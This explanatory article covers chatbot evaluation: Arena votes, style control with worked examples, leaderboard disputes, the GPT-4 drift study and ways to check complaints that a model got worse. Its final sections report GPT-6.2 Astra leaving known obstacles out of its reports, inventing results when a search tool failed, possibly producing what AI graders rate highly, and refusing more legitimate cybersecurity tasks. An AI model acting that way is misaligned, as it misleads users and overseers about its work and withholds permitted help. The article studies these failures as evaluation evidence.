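Benchmarks with checkable answers come closest to measuring ability alone. A program checks each answer, as in RLVR, so presentation rarely affects the score. But a refusal counts as a failure, a wordy answer can hit a length limit before it reaches the result, and the program may mark a correct answer wrong if its format is unexpected. The form of the question matters too, since most of the Oxford team's warm models kept their multiple-choice scores but made more errors in free text. Fixed questions can also leak into training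 data and raise a score without improving the model at anything else.

Blind votes measure which answers people prefer. The best-known source of these votes is Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and only votes cast before that point count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Users keep supplying new prompts, which makes memorized answers less useful, and they can judge things no program can check, such as whether a condolence message is kind. But a vote doesn't separate content from presentation, and a voter who doesn't know the subject may miss an error.

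AI judges share many of these human preferences and have others of their own. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of benchmarks that use AI judges, found no correlation between the judges' preferences and more concrete measures of a model's quality. Judges may also favor their own writing. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose those same answers.

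However, some apparent self-preference is ordinary error. A judge that can't solve a hard problem will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer, but it will also vote for other models' wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared how often judges made each mistake on 37,448 queries, and only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. A developer can avoid most of this problem by choosing a judge unrelated to either model it compares.

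### How style control works

Style control is a statistical correction that estimates how two models would compare if their answers had the same length and layout. Arena introduced it in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, built it on the Bradley–Terry model, which here gives each chatbot a strength s instead of giving each answer a reward. Without any correction, the chance that model A beats model B is

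P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B).

Style control adds a term for each measured difference between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The z terms are the differences in length, headings, bold phrases and lists. Each γ is a style coefficient, which measures how much the corresponding difference affects votes. Logistic regression estimates the strengths and coefficients together by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable.

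The regression can separate style from strength because the same models are compared many times with answers of varying length. The length coefficient, γ₁, rises if voters tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, while a model's estimated strength rises if it keeps winning when the lengths are equal.

Li and colleagues measure length as a proportion:

z₁ = (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B),

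where L_A and L_B are the lengths in tokens. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a z₁ of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but a reader would notice only the second.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, A's answers are always twice as long as B's, and their layouts match. Suppose also that the regression, fitted to all the votes on the site, gives a γ₁ of 0.9.

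- The observed log-odds are log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, or about 0.41.
- Doubling the length gives a z₁ of 1/3, so style accounts for 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30.
- The remaining 0.105 gives a win rate of σ(0.105), or 52.6%.

Arena reports strengths in rating points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400 / ln(10), or about 174 points.

| | Log-odds | Win rate | Rating points |
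|---|---|---|---|
| A's observed lead | 0.41 | 60% | 70 |
| Length alone | 0.30 | 57.4% | 52 |
| Lead after style control | 0.11 | 52.6% | 18 |

About three-quarters of A's lead in the raw ranking came from length. After adjusting for length, A is still ahead, but only by a small margin.

### How the rankings moved

Style control changed the 2024 leaderboard noticeably. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the then-current ChatGPT model, and Llama 3.1 405B came third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features, as it did in the PRISM ratings. The new order also matched a common complaint that Claude had ranked lower than people expected from using it, but this is weak confirmation because their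 opinions may also reflect their taste in style.

Arena later tested two more features, the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted into five categories from very negative to very positive. Controlling for these moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down and Claude 3.7 up. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative answers beat neutral ones with 54%, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Because each tone has a single coefficient, the analysis can't show how the best tone depends on the request.

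By October 2026, style control was the default view of Arena's text leaderboard, according to *Chatbot Arena* on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. In August 2025, it made ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings, without style control, the default for the search leaderboard because style affected votes on search answers differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

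The same technique can adjust for other biases. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into blind comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the same company's model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

### What the correction misses

Style control is observational. It estimates how length affects people's preferences from answers that chatbots have already written, and the longer answers may also have been better. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and more useful. The regression attributes some of the explanation's benefit to length, so a model that explains its reasoning well can get too low a rating.

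The error could be large. If half of the 0.30 in the worked example reflected useful content, only 0.15 should be subtracted from A's lead. A's corrected win rate would then be 56%, and its lead would be 44 points instead of 18. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomized trials, which could show how much of the effect comes from length itself. A trial would have to change the length of answers without changing their content, for instance by including text that adds no information, as in the padding test for raters.

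The correction also adjusts only for measured features. The original version counts tokens, headings, bold phrases and lists, but not flattery, confidence or humor. If voters like a model for its jokes, that preference still raises its estimated strength and looks like ability. A developer can exploit this gap by training for appealing features that the regression leaves out.

The coefficients are also averages over all users and requests. LMArena (2025) found them fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025, but they can still be wrong for a particular user or request.

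Even with a perfect correction for style, votes would still measure preference rather than ability. Voters who can't tell that a date or a drug dose is wrong will miss the error whether the answer is short and plain or long and formatted.

### From AlpacaEval to fact-checking

Length correction began with tests scored by AI judges. In one such automatic test, AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and the model's score is its win rate. Longer answers tended to win, and developers took advantage of this. Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”* describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers reported in April 2024 that it outperformed GPT-4 on the test. Such models did not perform well in real use.

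In response, AlpacaEval added a length-controlled win rate. The method fits a regression to the judge's choices that includes the difference in length between answers, then sets that difference to zero to calculate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. WildBench, which also uses AI judges, added a length correction too. These corrections reduce the incentive to pad answers, but they leave the judge's other preferences in place. Li and colleagues cite AlpacaEval's method as a precedent for style control, which applies the same idea to human votes and corrects for layout as well as length.

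Other leaderboards control for more features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time. A voter who has waited a minute may judge an answer more harshly, even though loading time isn't part of its style.

In July 2026 Arena began checking facts directly. It samples comparisons, extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and has search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. Arena then fits a single rating to the factual results and the human votes, giving the factual results 25% of the weight.

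The first analysis covered more than two million claims, and about 87% of those in ordinary text conversations were true. As the weight on factuality increased, OpenAI's and Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. Factuality and human preference were only weakly positively correlated, so each gives information the other lacks.

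Factuality is an incomplete measure of ability. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false, so a model could do well on factuality alone by making no checkable claims. The human votes in the combined rating prevent this. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) acknowledges that the checks are pedantic, and that most people would prefer a detailed answer that is 90% true to a nearly empty one that is entirely true. The checks also miss false statements about the conversation itself, such as a claim to have run tests that the model never ran. The factuality ranking is off by default.

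### Llama 4 Maverick

All these corrections assume that the model on the leaderboard is the one people can use. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and announced that one of its models, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place, but the score belonged to "an experimental chat version". According to Lambert, Meta had tuned this version for Arena's voters, and it gave long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The Maverick that Meta released had a more ordinary tone, and Arena later ranked it far down the leaderboard.

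Arena's operators published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, they said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". They added the released version to the site and promised to revise their rules.

The episode suggests that tuning a model for voters can raise it many places in the ranking. It can't show how much of that rise came from style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. The later test of emojis and tone supports a large role for style, since controlling for them lowered the experimental version's rank. But readers could not have learned from any statistical correction that the ranked model differed from the one they could download.

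Arena has tightened its rules in stages. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in May, if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before a release, the released model's score stayed "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes. From September 2025, if a model had first been tested anonymously, Arena marked its score "preliminary" until enough new votes came in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that companies offering a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the model they will release. Arena removes the score if the released model turns out to differ.

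### The dispute over private testing

Companies have strong reasons to seek an advantage on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) noted that people were using its scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. He was discussing *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique by researchers at Cohere Labs, the Allen Institute for AI, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions.

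According to the critique, companies could privately test many variants of a model and publish only the scores they liked. Another complaint is that developers of proprietary models received much more data from Arena than developers of open models, which helped them fit their models to Arena's voters. A third is that Arena retired many models without notice, which made the rankings less reliable. The ratings compare models that were never paired directly through the opponents they share, and removing models weakens those links.

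Choosing the highest-rated of several variants inflates the score even if all are equally good. If a company tests ten such variants and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 15 points above the true rating. New votes after release remove this error, which is why the "provisional" and "preliminary" labels help. But if the variants differ in style, the company can pick the one voters like best, and its higher rating will persist as new votes come in. Style control then removes only the part of the advantage that comes from the features it measures.

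LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the critique's factual claims. The critique put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, while LMArena counted 40.9% and said the lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The critique also reported a gain of up to 112% from training on Arena data. LMArena replied that this gain was on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, and so did not show an equal gain in human votes. It also said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

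These corrections weaken the critique's estimates of how much companies gained, but they don't resolve its complaint about selection. LMArena's May 2025 policy allowed companies to test several unreleased variants, receive the ratings privately and see samples from up to 20% of the votes. The 2026 rules still allow private testing of several variants. LMArena acted on the complaint about retired models, and since June 2025 it has kept a public list of models it has withdrawn from voting.

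### Testing the “just style” claim

The claim that preference training changes only style would be hard to refute using only votes and AI judges. Two results from 2023 supported it. LIMA, a Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, gave answers that people often liked about as much as those of far more heavily trained chatbots. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its manner so well that crowd workers missed the gap in accuracy.

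Neither team tested preference training, because both fine-tuned their models only on example answers. The second result also weakens the first, because if crowd workers can overlook a large gap in accuracy, their approval of LIMA's answers is poor evidence that its abilities matched its rivals'.

Benchmarks with checkable answers give better evidence. Llama 3 and Tülu 3 showed gains, as described earlier, and Lambert notes that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, another open model, also reported broad gains from preference training. Style alone is unlikely to explain these gains, because a friendlier tone can't make a program pass its tests. However, the developers were reporting on recipes they had already chosen to release, so their results are weak evidence of how often preference training fails.

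Lambert also describes a trade-off in the development of Olmo 3. Some versions scored higher on chat tests with AI judges, but the developers released one that did better in mathematics, coding and reasoning. He warns more generally that repeated rounds of preference training, or very large amounts of it, can improve a model's chat scores while making it worse at mathematics and code.

Testing a model many times on the same problem can show whether preference training added something new or made the model more reliable at what it could already do. Suppose it solves a problem in 20% of attempts before training and 60% afterwards. Its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts rises only from 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) to 99.99%. This is the pattern we would expect if Meta's explanation of Llama 3's gains is right, and the model could already produce the right reasoning but often failed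 to select it. Users still benefit, because most people ask only once. If a model never solved the problem in hundreds of attempts before training but regularly solves it afterwards, the training has probably added something new.

Lambert also argues that a change of style isn't trivial, because style is closely tied to the information itself, and a familiar story retold well can become a bestseller. In his view, a model that is more enjoyable to use is valuable whatever its benchmark scores. His examples include Llama 3 Instruct, whose high Arena rank people generally attribute to answers that were more succinct and clever than its rivals', and Starling Beta, which rose ten places with longer answers that helped raters.

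This defense works well when presentation helps readers understand or use correct content. It works less well when readers can't check the content, because good presentation can then hide mistakes. In Arena's factuality data, human preference scores rose over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more factual. Google's and Anthropic's models stayed about as factual over the preceding year, so their rising preference scores must have come mostly from something else, which could be style, better reasoning or better code.

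A developer can test whether preference training changed a chatbot's style, its ability or both by comparing the versions from just before and just after the training, with the same prompts and settings. Free-text questions with checkable answers show changes in ability. Blind votes, analysed with and without style control, show how much of any gain in preference depends on length and layout. Results vary between training runs. Rufus-Air's final RLHF run raised its win rates but barely changed its benchmark scores, so most of the gain probably came from presentation. By contrast, the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested made their chatbot less accurate on open factual questions.

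## Judging a complaint that the model has become worse

A developer with both checkpoints can compare a model before and after training. Most people who hear that a chatbot has become worse have only the finished service, where the model, its instructions and the servers can all change at once. When GPT-5 launched, for example, a broken router, a colder tone and the loss of GPT-4o all led to complaints. Six checks, done in this order, make such causes easier to separate:

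1. Fix the model version and its settings.
2. Rerun saved prompts on the old and new versions.
3. Score the content of the answers with the formatting removed.
4. Count refusals and unfinished tasks separately from wrong answers.
5. Have people compare answers without knowing which version wrote them, and apply style control to their votes.
6. Check the system prompt, the routing and the servers.

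Skipping an early check can spoil the later ones. In 2023, a widely reported study of GPT-4 did the first two checks but initially skipped the third, so a change of format looked like a sharp drop in programming ability.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same prompts. Users had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the results seemed to prove them right. Asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was correct 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that would run exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

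The June version of GPT-4 scored lower than the March version on the programming problems because of how it formatted its answers. It had begun to put its programs between code fences, lines of three backticks that make a chat window display the text between them as code. The backticks aren't valid Python, so an answer that includes them fails to run even if the program inside is correct. When the researchers later removed the extra text, the June version's score rose from 10% to 70% while the March version's stayed at 52%, which shows that GPT-4 had become better at these problems.

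The prime-number result had a different flaw. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out within days that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "prime". They also tested composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, the study had mistaken this change in behavior for a loss of capability.

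Chen, Zaharia and Zou then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%. The June score fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since a model that always gives the same answer would score 50%. The March score is too high for a model that was only guessing "prime". Some of the decline was therefore real under that prompt, though it was 33 points rather than the original 95. They attributed it partly to the June version not following an instruction to reason step by step, which is itself a change in behavior.

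Narayanan and Kapoor took the users' complaints seriously. A product built around a model's behavior can stop working when that behavior changes, even if the new model is at least as capable. For example, an application that sent GPT-4's output straight to a Python interpreter broke in June.

### Fixing the version and rerunning old prompts

A team investigating a complaint needs to know the exact version of the model, because companies offer several models under one product name and replace them over time. It also needs to record the system prompt, the available tools, any length limit and the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers). These settings can change by accident. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, some cheaper models in the family can run with reasoning switched off, but GPT-6 Astra can't, so moving a task from one of those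 models to Astra may change the reasoning effort.

The way a tester connects a model to a task can also greatly affect its score. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard setup. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Comparing an old score from one setup with a new score from the other would show a change of about 30 points even if the model had not changed.

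A review may also accurately describe a pre-release version that differs from the one customers get. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them.

The saved prompts should be real requests from before the complaint. A team that writes prompts afterwards will tend to look for the fault that users have described. The collection also needs cases with opposite correct answers, such as prime and composite numbers, or requests the model should refuse and similar ones it should answer. If the company has withdrawn the old version, the team has to rely on saved answers. Saving several answers to each prompt helps, because they vary from one try to the next.

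Even a careful rerun can miss a real decline. Suppose that a model's score on 500 questions falls from 80% to 77%. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 500) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

The 3-point fall is only about 1.2 standard errors. If nothing had changed, chance would still produce a fall at least that large about one time in eight. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 2, so the result is also compatible with serious damage. A company that reports "no significant change" from such a test hasn't shown that its scores stayed the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 2,900 questions for each version.

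Giving both versions the same questions can make the test more sensitive, because the team can set aside the questions that both got right or both got wrong. Suppose the new version fails 35 questions that the old one answered correctly, and correctly answers 20 that the old one failed. The net loss is still 15 questions, or 3 points, but its standard error is √(35 + 20), or about 7.4 questions, so the loss is now 2.0 standard errors. This improvement in sensitivity depends on how often the two versions get the same questions right or wrong. If the new version failed 92 questions that the old one got right and correctly answered 77 that the old one failed, the net loss would be back to about 1.2 standard errors.

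An average can also hide a large loss in one area. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), gives an example from GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model. The model scored 3 points lower than its predecessor on an index of coding tasks, but 14 points lower on one component, answering questions about a body of code. A programmer who mainly used it for such questions would have had good reason to complain about a much larger decline than the index showed.

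### Scoring content, refusals and unfinished work

To score content alone, a script can remove code fences from programs before running them, turn headings and lists into plain text, and accept a correct number in any format. For the Linux question, `kill 4821` should get the same credit in a sentence as in a code block. The team should still record formatting errors separately, because they matter to any application that passes the output to another program.

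Refusals and unfinished tasks also need to be counted separately. Suppose the old version finishes 95 of 100 tasks and gets 76 right, while the new one finishes 80 and gets 68 right. The overall score has fallen from 76% to 68%, but accuracy on finished tasks has risen from 80% to 85%. The new version may have abandoned the hardest tasks, which would raise its accuracy on the rest, so a fairer comparison uses only the tasks that both versions finished. Users still get eight fewer correct results, but the developer now knows to investigate why the new version stops early.

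A model that stops early may have refused, reached a length limit, paused for the user to answer a question, or reported that it had finished when it hadn't. Waiting for an answer can be intended behavior. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to ask more questions when the answer could materially change the result, and warned developers that it might stop where a user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. A false report of success is worse because the user may not discover it until later.

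The next step is a blind comparison, because people who have read that a new model is worse may notice faults they would have overlooked before. They should see the two versions' answers side by side, in random order and without names. It helps to ask them separately which answer is correct and which is easier to use. If their preference for the old version disappears once style control adjusts for length and layout, the complaint is probably about presentation. A small team can't detect small differences this way, because with 200 votes the margin of error on an even split is about 7 percentage points either way, before any correction for style.

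### Faults in the service around the model

If a fixed version of the model passes these tests but users still get bad answers, the likely cause is the product around it. The team can send the same prompts directly to the model, without the app's system prompt, and compare the answers with the app's. It should also repeat the prompts at different times and from different accounts, because server faults can come and go.

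Some of Claude's answers got worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes this to three bugs in serving, the work of running a trained model on the computers that answer requests. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong servers, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Another bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. A third could make the system skip the most probable next token.

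These bugs left the model's parameters unchanged, but the affected users did get worse answers. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand, a common suspicion among users. A test run on an unaffected server would have found no fault, so an investigator can't reject a complaint just because one test found nothing wrong.

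In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made similar complaints. In April, Anthropic attributed them to three changes in the product. One, made in March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium so that users would wait less. Another, released later that month, was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it do so on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repeated itself.

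The third change was an instruction to be brief, which Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt on April 16. It limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. When the company investigated the complaints, it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. It withdrew the instruction on April 20. Removing one line at a time gives stronger evidence of cause than comparing the product before and after a release, because everything else stays the same. A 500-question test can easily miss a loss of about this size.

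According to 极客公园, GPT-6.2's programming interface discards the model's earlier reasoning if an application edits the start of the conversation or switches to a fallback model. If an application routinely trims old messages, GPT-6.2 could therefore lose track of its work, and the developer might wrongly blame the model.

### Style instructions with side effects

Anthropic's experience raises the question of whether a request for one style usually changes other qualities. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, using 13 style words common in chatbot research, including "friendly", "professional" and "expert". They had eight models reply to opening messages in everyday and task-based conversations, with a neutral prompt and with a request for a single style. An AI judge compared each styled reply with the neutral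 one on the other qualities. A win rate of 50% for the styled replies would mean the request made no difference.

Some side effects were large. When Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, was asked to be friendly in everyday conversations, the judge found its reply the more professional one only 16% of the time. The effects can also be asymmetric. In task-based conversations, asking for expertise made models seem more curious, but asking for curiosity made them seem less expert.

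The latest version of the study, from November 2026, doesn't test whether asking for concision makes a model seem less expert. "Concise" isn't one of the 13 words, and the researchers held the target length fixed. The nearest result is that models asked to sound expert added mechanisms, alternatives and unusual cases, which could hide the answer the user needed and made the reply seem less efficient. But expertise and efficiency can be compatible. In task-based conversations, Gemma 4 E4B beat its neutral reply on expertise 60% of the time when asked only to be expert, and 61% when asked to be efficient as well. This result comes from one small model.

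Cho and colleagues also tried four ways of undoing a side effect. The simplest was to address it in the prompt, as in "Please be friendly but professional". Two others used the replies to these longer prompts as training examples, either for fine-tuning or as the preferred answers in DPO. The fourth, steering, adjusts the model's internal activations while it writes. The table shows the average results for the side effects the researchers chose to treat.

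| Method | Gain in the suppressed or distorted quality, in points | Loss in the requested style, in points | Cases where the requested style disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 28.5 | 13.5 | 12.5% |
| Steering | 19.2 | 21.9 | 41.7% |
| DPO | 29.8 | 26.9 | 58.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 26.6 | 22.1 | 16.7% |

Every method weakened the style the user had asked for, probably because the same words affect both that style and the quality being corrected. Friendly replies used words such as "wonderful" and "great", and the corrected replies sounded more professional partly because they dropped those words. Prompting had the best overall balance, with the smallest loss in the requested style and nearly as large a gain in the other quality as DPO. The comparison isn't exact, because prompting was tested on all eight models and the other methods only on the six with open weights. Cho and colleagues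 also treated only side effects that ran against what the words' meanings would suggest, so these averages may not apply to ordinary side effects.

A complaint that a model has become worse may stem from a new line about tone in the system prompt, which can make the model seem less competent. The study measured only how first replies came across to an AI judge, not whether they were correct, so it can't show that a style instruction reduces ability. Anthropic's coding tests did show this for an instruction to be brief.

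### GPT-6.2 Astra

Benchmark results and users' impressions diverged recently with GPT-6.2 Astra. In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 17, 2026), OpenAI promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The company's figures support this. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It gained 9 points on a test of scientific tasks.

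Outside testers also found gains, though not everywhere. In a test by the research institute Epoch AI, Astra solved 7 of 68 open mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, up from the previous record of 3. On a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, it scored 62, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Mowshowitz notes that the two tie at 62 when Fable runs one step below its highest reasoning effort. But Astra's score on the same company's coding index stayed at 53, the same as GPT-6 Astra's.

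The default style had changed too. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as tending to give detailed answers with lists, tables and recurring phrases, and offers developers sample prompts that ask for clear, concise paragraphs. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the guide to the new model describes it as more concise and suggests that developers reconsider any instruction to be concise. An application that kept its old instruction would make an already brief model write even less. A developer can test for this by running the new model with and without the instruction.

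Many early reviews were harsh. Testers complained of unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and summaries that were needlessly hard to understand, Keverenge reports. The most detailed account came from Theo Browne, a programmer with a large following, whose complaints 极客公园 summarizes:

- When Browne asked why some copies of a project were slow to set up, Astra wrote four long paragraphs about how a package manager stores files. Claude Opus 5.5 answered the same question in one sentence: the drive was too slow.
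- Instructions in the system prompt to explain things as simply as possible made no difference.
- After two hours of work on a video game level, Astra stopped to ask about an internal temporary file whose name meant nothing to Browne.
- On a project to rewrite a compiler in another programming language, it ran for seven days without an improvement and made the compiler 56% slower while trying to reduce its size. Told to stop working on size, it ran for another four days and delivered nothing.

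Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, found that Astra's writing was so terse that it was hard to understand, and that the model often stopped halfway through coding jobs. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called it unstable and odd, and saw no clear improvement over its predecessor.

Astra also drew praise, some of it from the same people. Browne rated its code reviews highly and credited it with a server design that saved $25,000 a month. Mollick used it to build an interactive space elevator. Other testers liked its 3D work and its ability to find problems that other models missed. OpenAI's Sam Altman partly conceded the criticism on launch day. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the models very smart but said OpenAI had more work to do on "making the models nice to work with".

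The late changes Sottiaux described could explain some of the bad reviews, but probably not all of them. Ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz still found that most feedback was negative, and summed up the model as highly intelligent but very unwise. But that assessment may include opinions formed before the release, and nobody has published a blind comparison of the two Astra models on users' own saved prompts.

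The available measurements suggest that some complaints were about more than style. The table combines OpenAI's benchmark result with figures from Artificial Analysis and OpenAI's safety tests, as 极客公园 reports them.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Score on Agents' Last Exam | 73.1% | 78.3% |
| Score on the coding index | 53 | 53 |
| Hallucination rate on factual questions | 50% | 59% |
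| Known obstacles left out of reports | 11.1% | 22.3% |
| Invented results when a search tool failed | 7.6% | 23.0% |
| Legitimate cybersecurity tasks it would help with | 90.7% | 78.1% |

The clearest failure is when an agent doesn't tell the user about an obstacle, such as a missing file it needs. A user who gets a clean report of incomplete work has been misled, however well or badly the report is written. GPT-6.2 Astra left out such problems about twice as often as its predecessor, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior in a separate section called "Blocker Deception". In the card's overview, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the new models otherwise performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

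Brevity could have contributed, since a model that learns to write shorter reports may drop the sentence about the missing file. The published figures aren't enough to confirm this, but a developer could test it by asking the model to end every report with a line on unresolved problems. If the omissions nearly disappear, the shorter style is a plausible cause. If the model leaves the line blank or writes that there were none, the problem is honesty, and a longer report wouldn't solve it.

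Artificial Analysis bases its hallucination rate only on the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of replying that it doesn't know. Suppose both models answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, GPT-6 Astra would give about 20 wrong answers and GPT-6.2 Astra about 24. The newer model would answer just as many questions correctly but reply that it doesn't know less often. That is a change in style, but users would still get more false statements.

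The model probably helps less with cybersecurity because OpenAI adjusted its refusal boundaries before release, so a security researcher may get fewer answers even though the model is better at the subject.

Early stopping is harder to judge because the evidence comes from individual projects. Several testers reported it independently, and Browne's compiler is a serious failure, but there is no published count of how often it happens. The higher score on Agents' Last Exam seems to conflict with these reports. Both can be true if Astra does well on tasks with a clear goal and a grader, and badly when it has to work out what someone wants. Mowshowitz makes this argument and adds that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If so, benchmarks graded by AI models will overstate how useful it is to people.

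### Correct answers that users can't follow

Hard-to-read prose doesn't reduce a model's ability, but it can make the model much less useful. Suppose an older model gives the right answer 85% of the time, and users understand 90% of those answers well enough to act on them. They then get a usable result from about 77% of requests. If a newer model is right 90% of the time but users can follow only 60% of its correct answers, that share falls to 54%. Users would get nearly a third fewer usable results even though a benchmark would show a 5-point gain.

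Users who can't follow an explanation can't check it, so they have to trust the model, ask more questions or take the problem elsewhere, as Browne did. The risk is greater with a model that leaves obstacles out of its reports, because a reader who struggles with a report is less likely to notice the omission. The loss is small when nobody needs to read the output, for example when a program passes its tests and goes straight into use.

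A team can measure the loss by giving answers to people with the same background as its users and asking them to carry out the next step. It can then have a second model rewrite the answers in plain language and see whether a new group of readers does better. The second model should see only the answer, not the question, so that it can't solve the problem itself. If the rewritten answers work, the first model had the right content and the developer needs to fix its style. If they don't, the original answers were probably missing something that rewording couldn't add.
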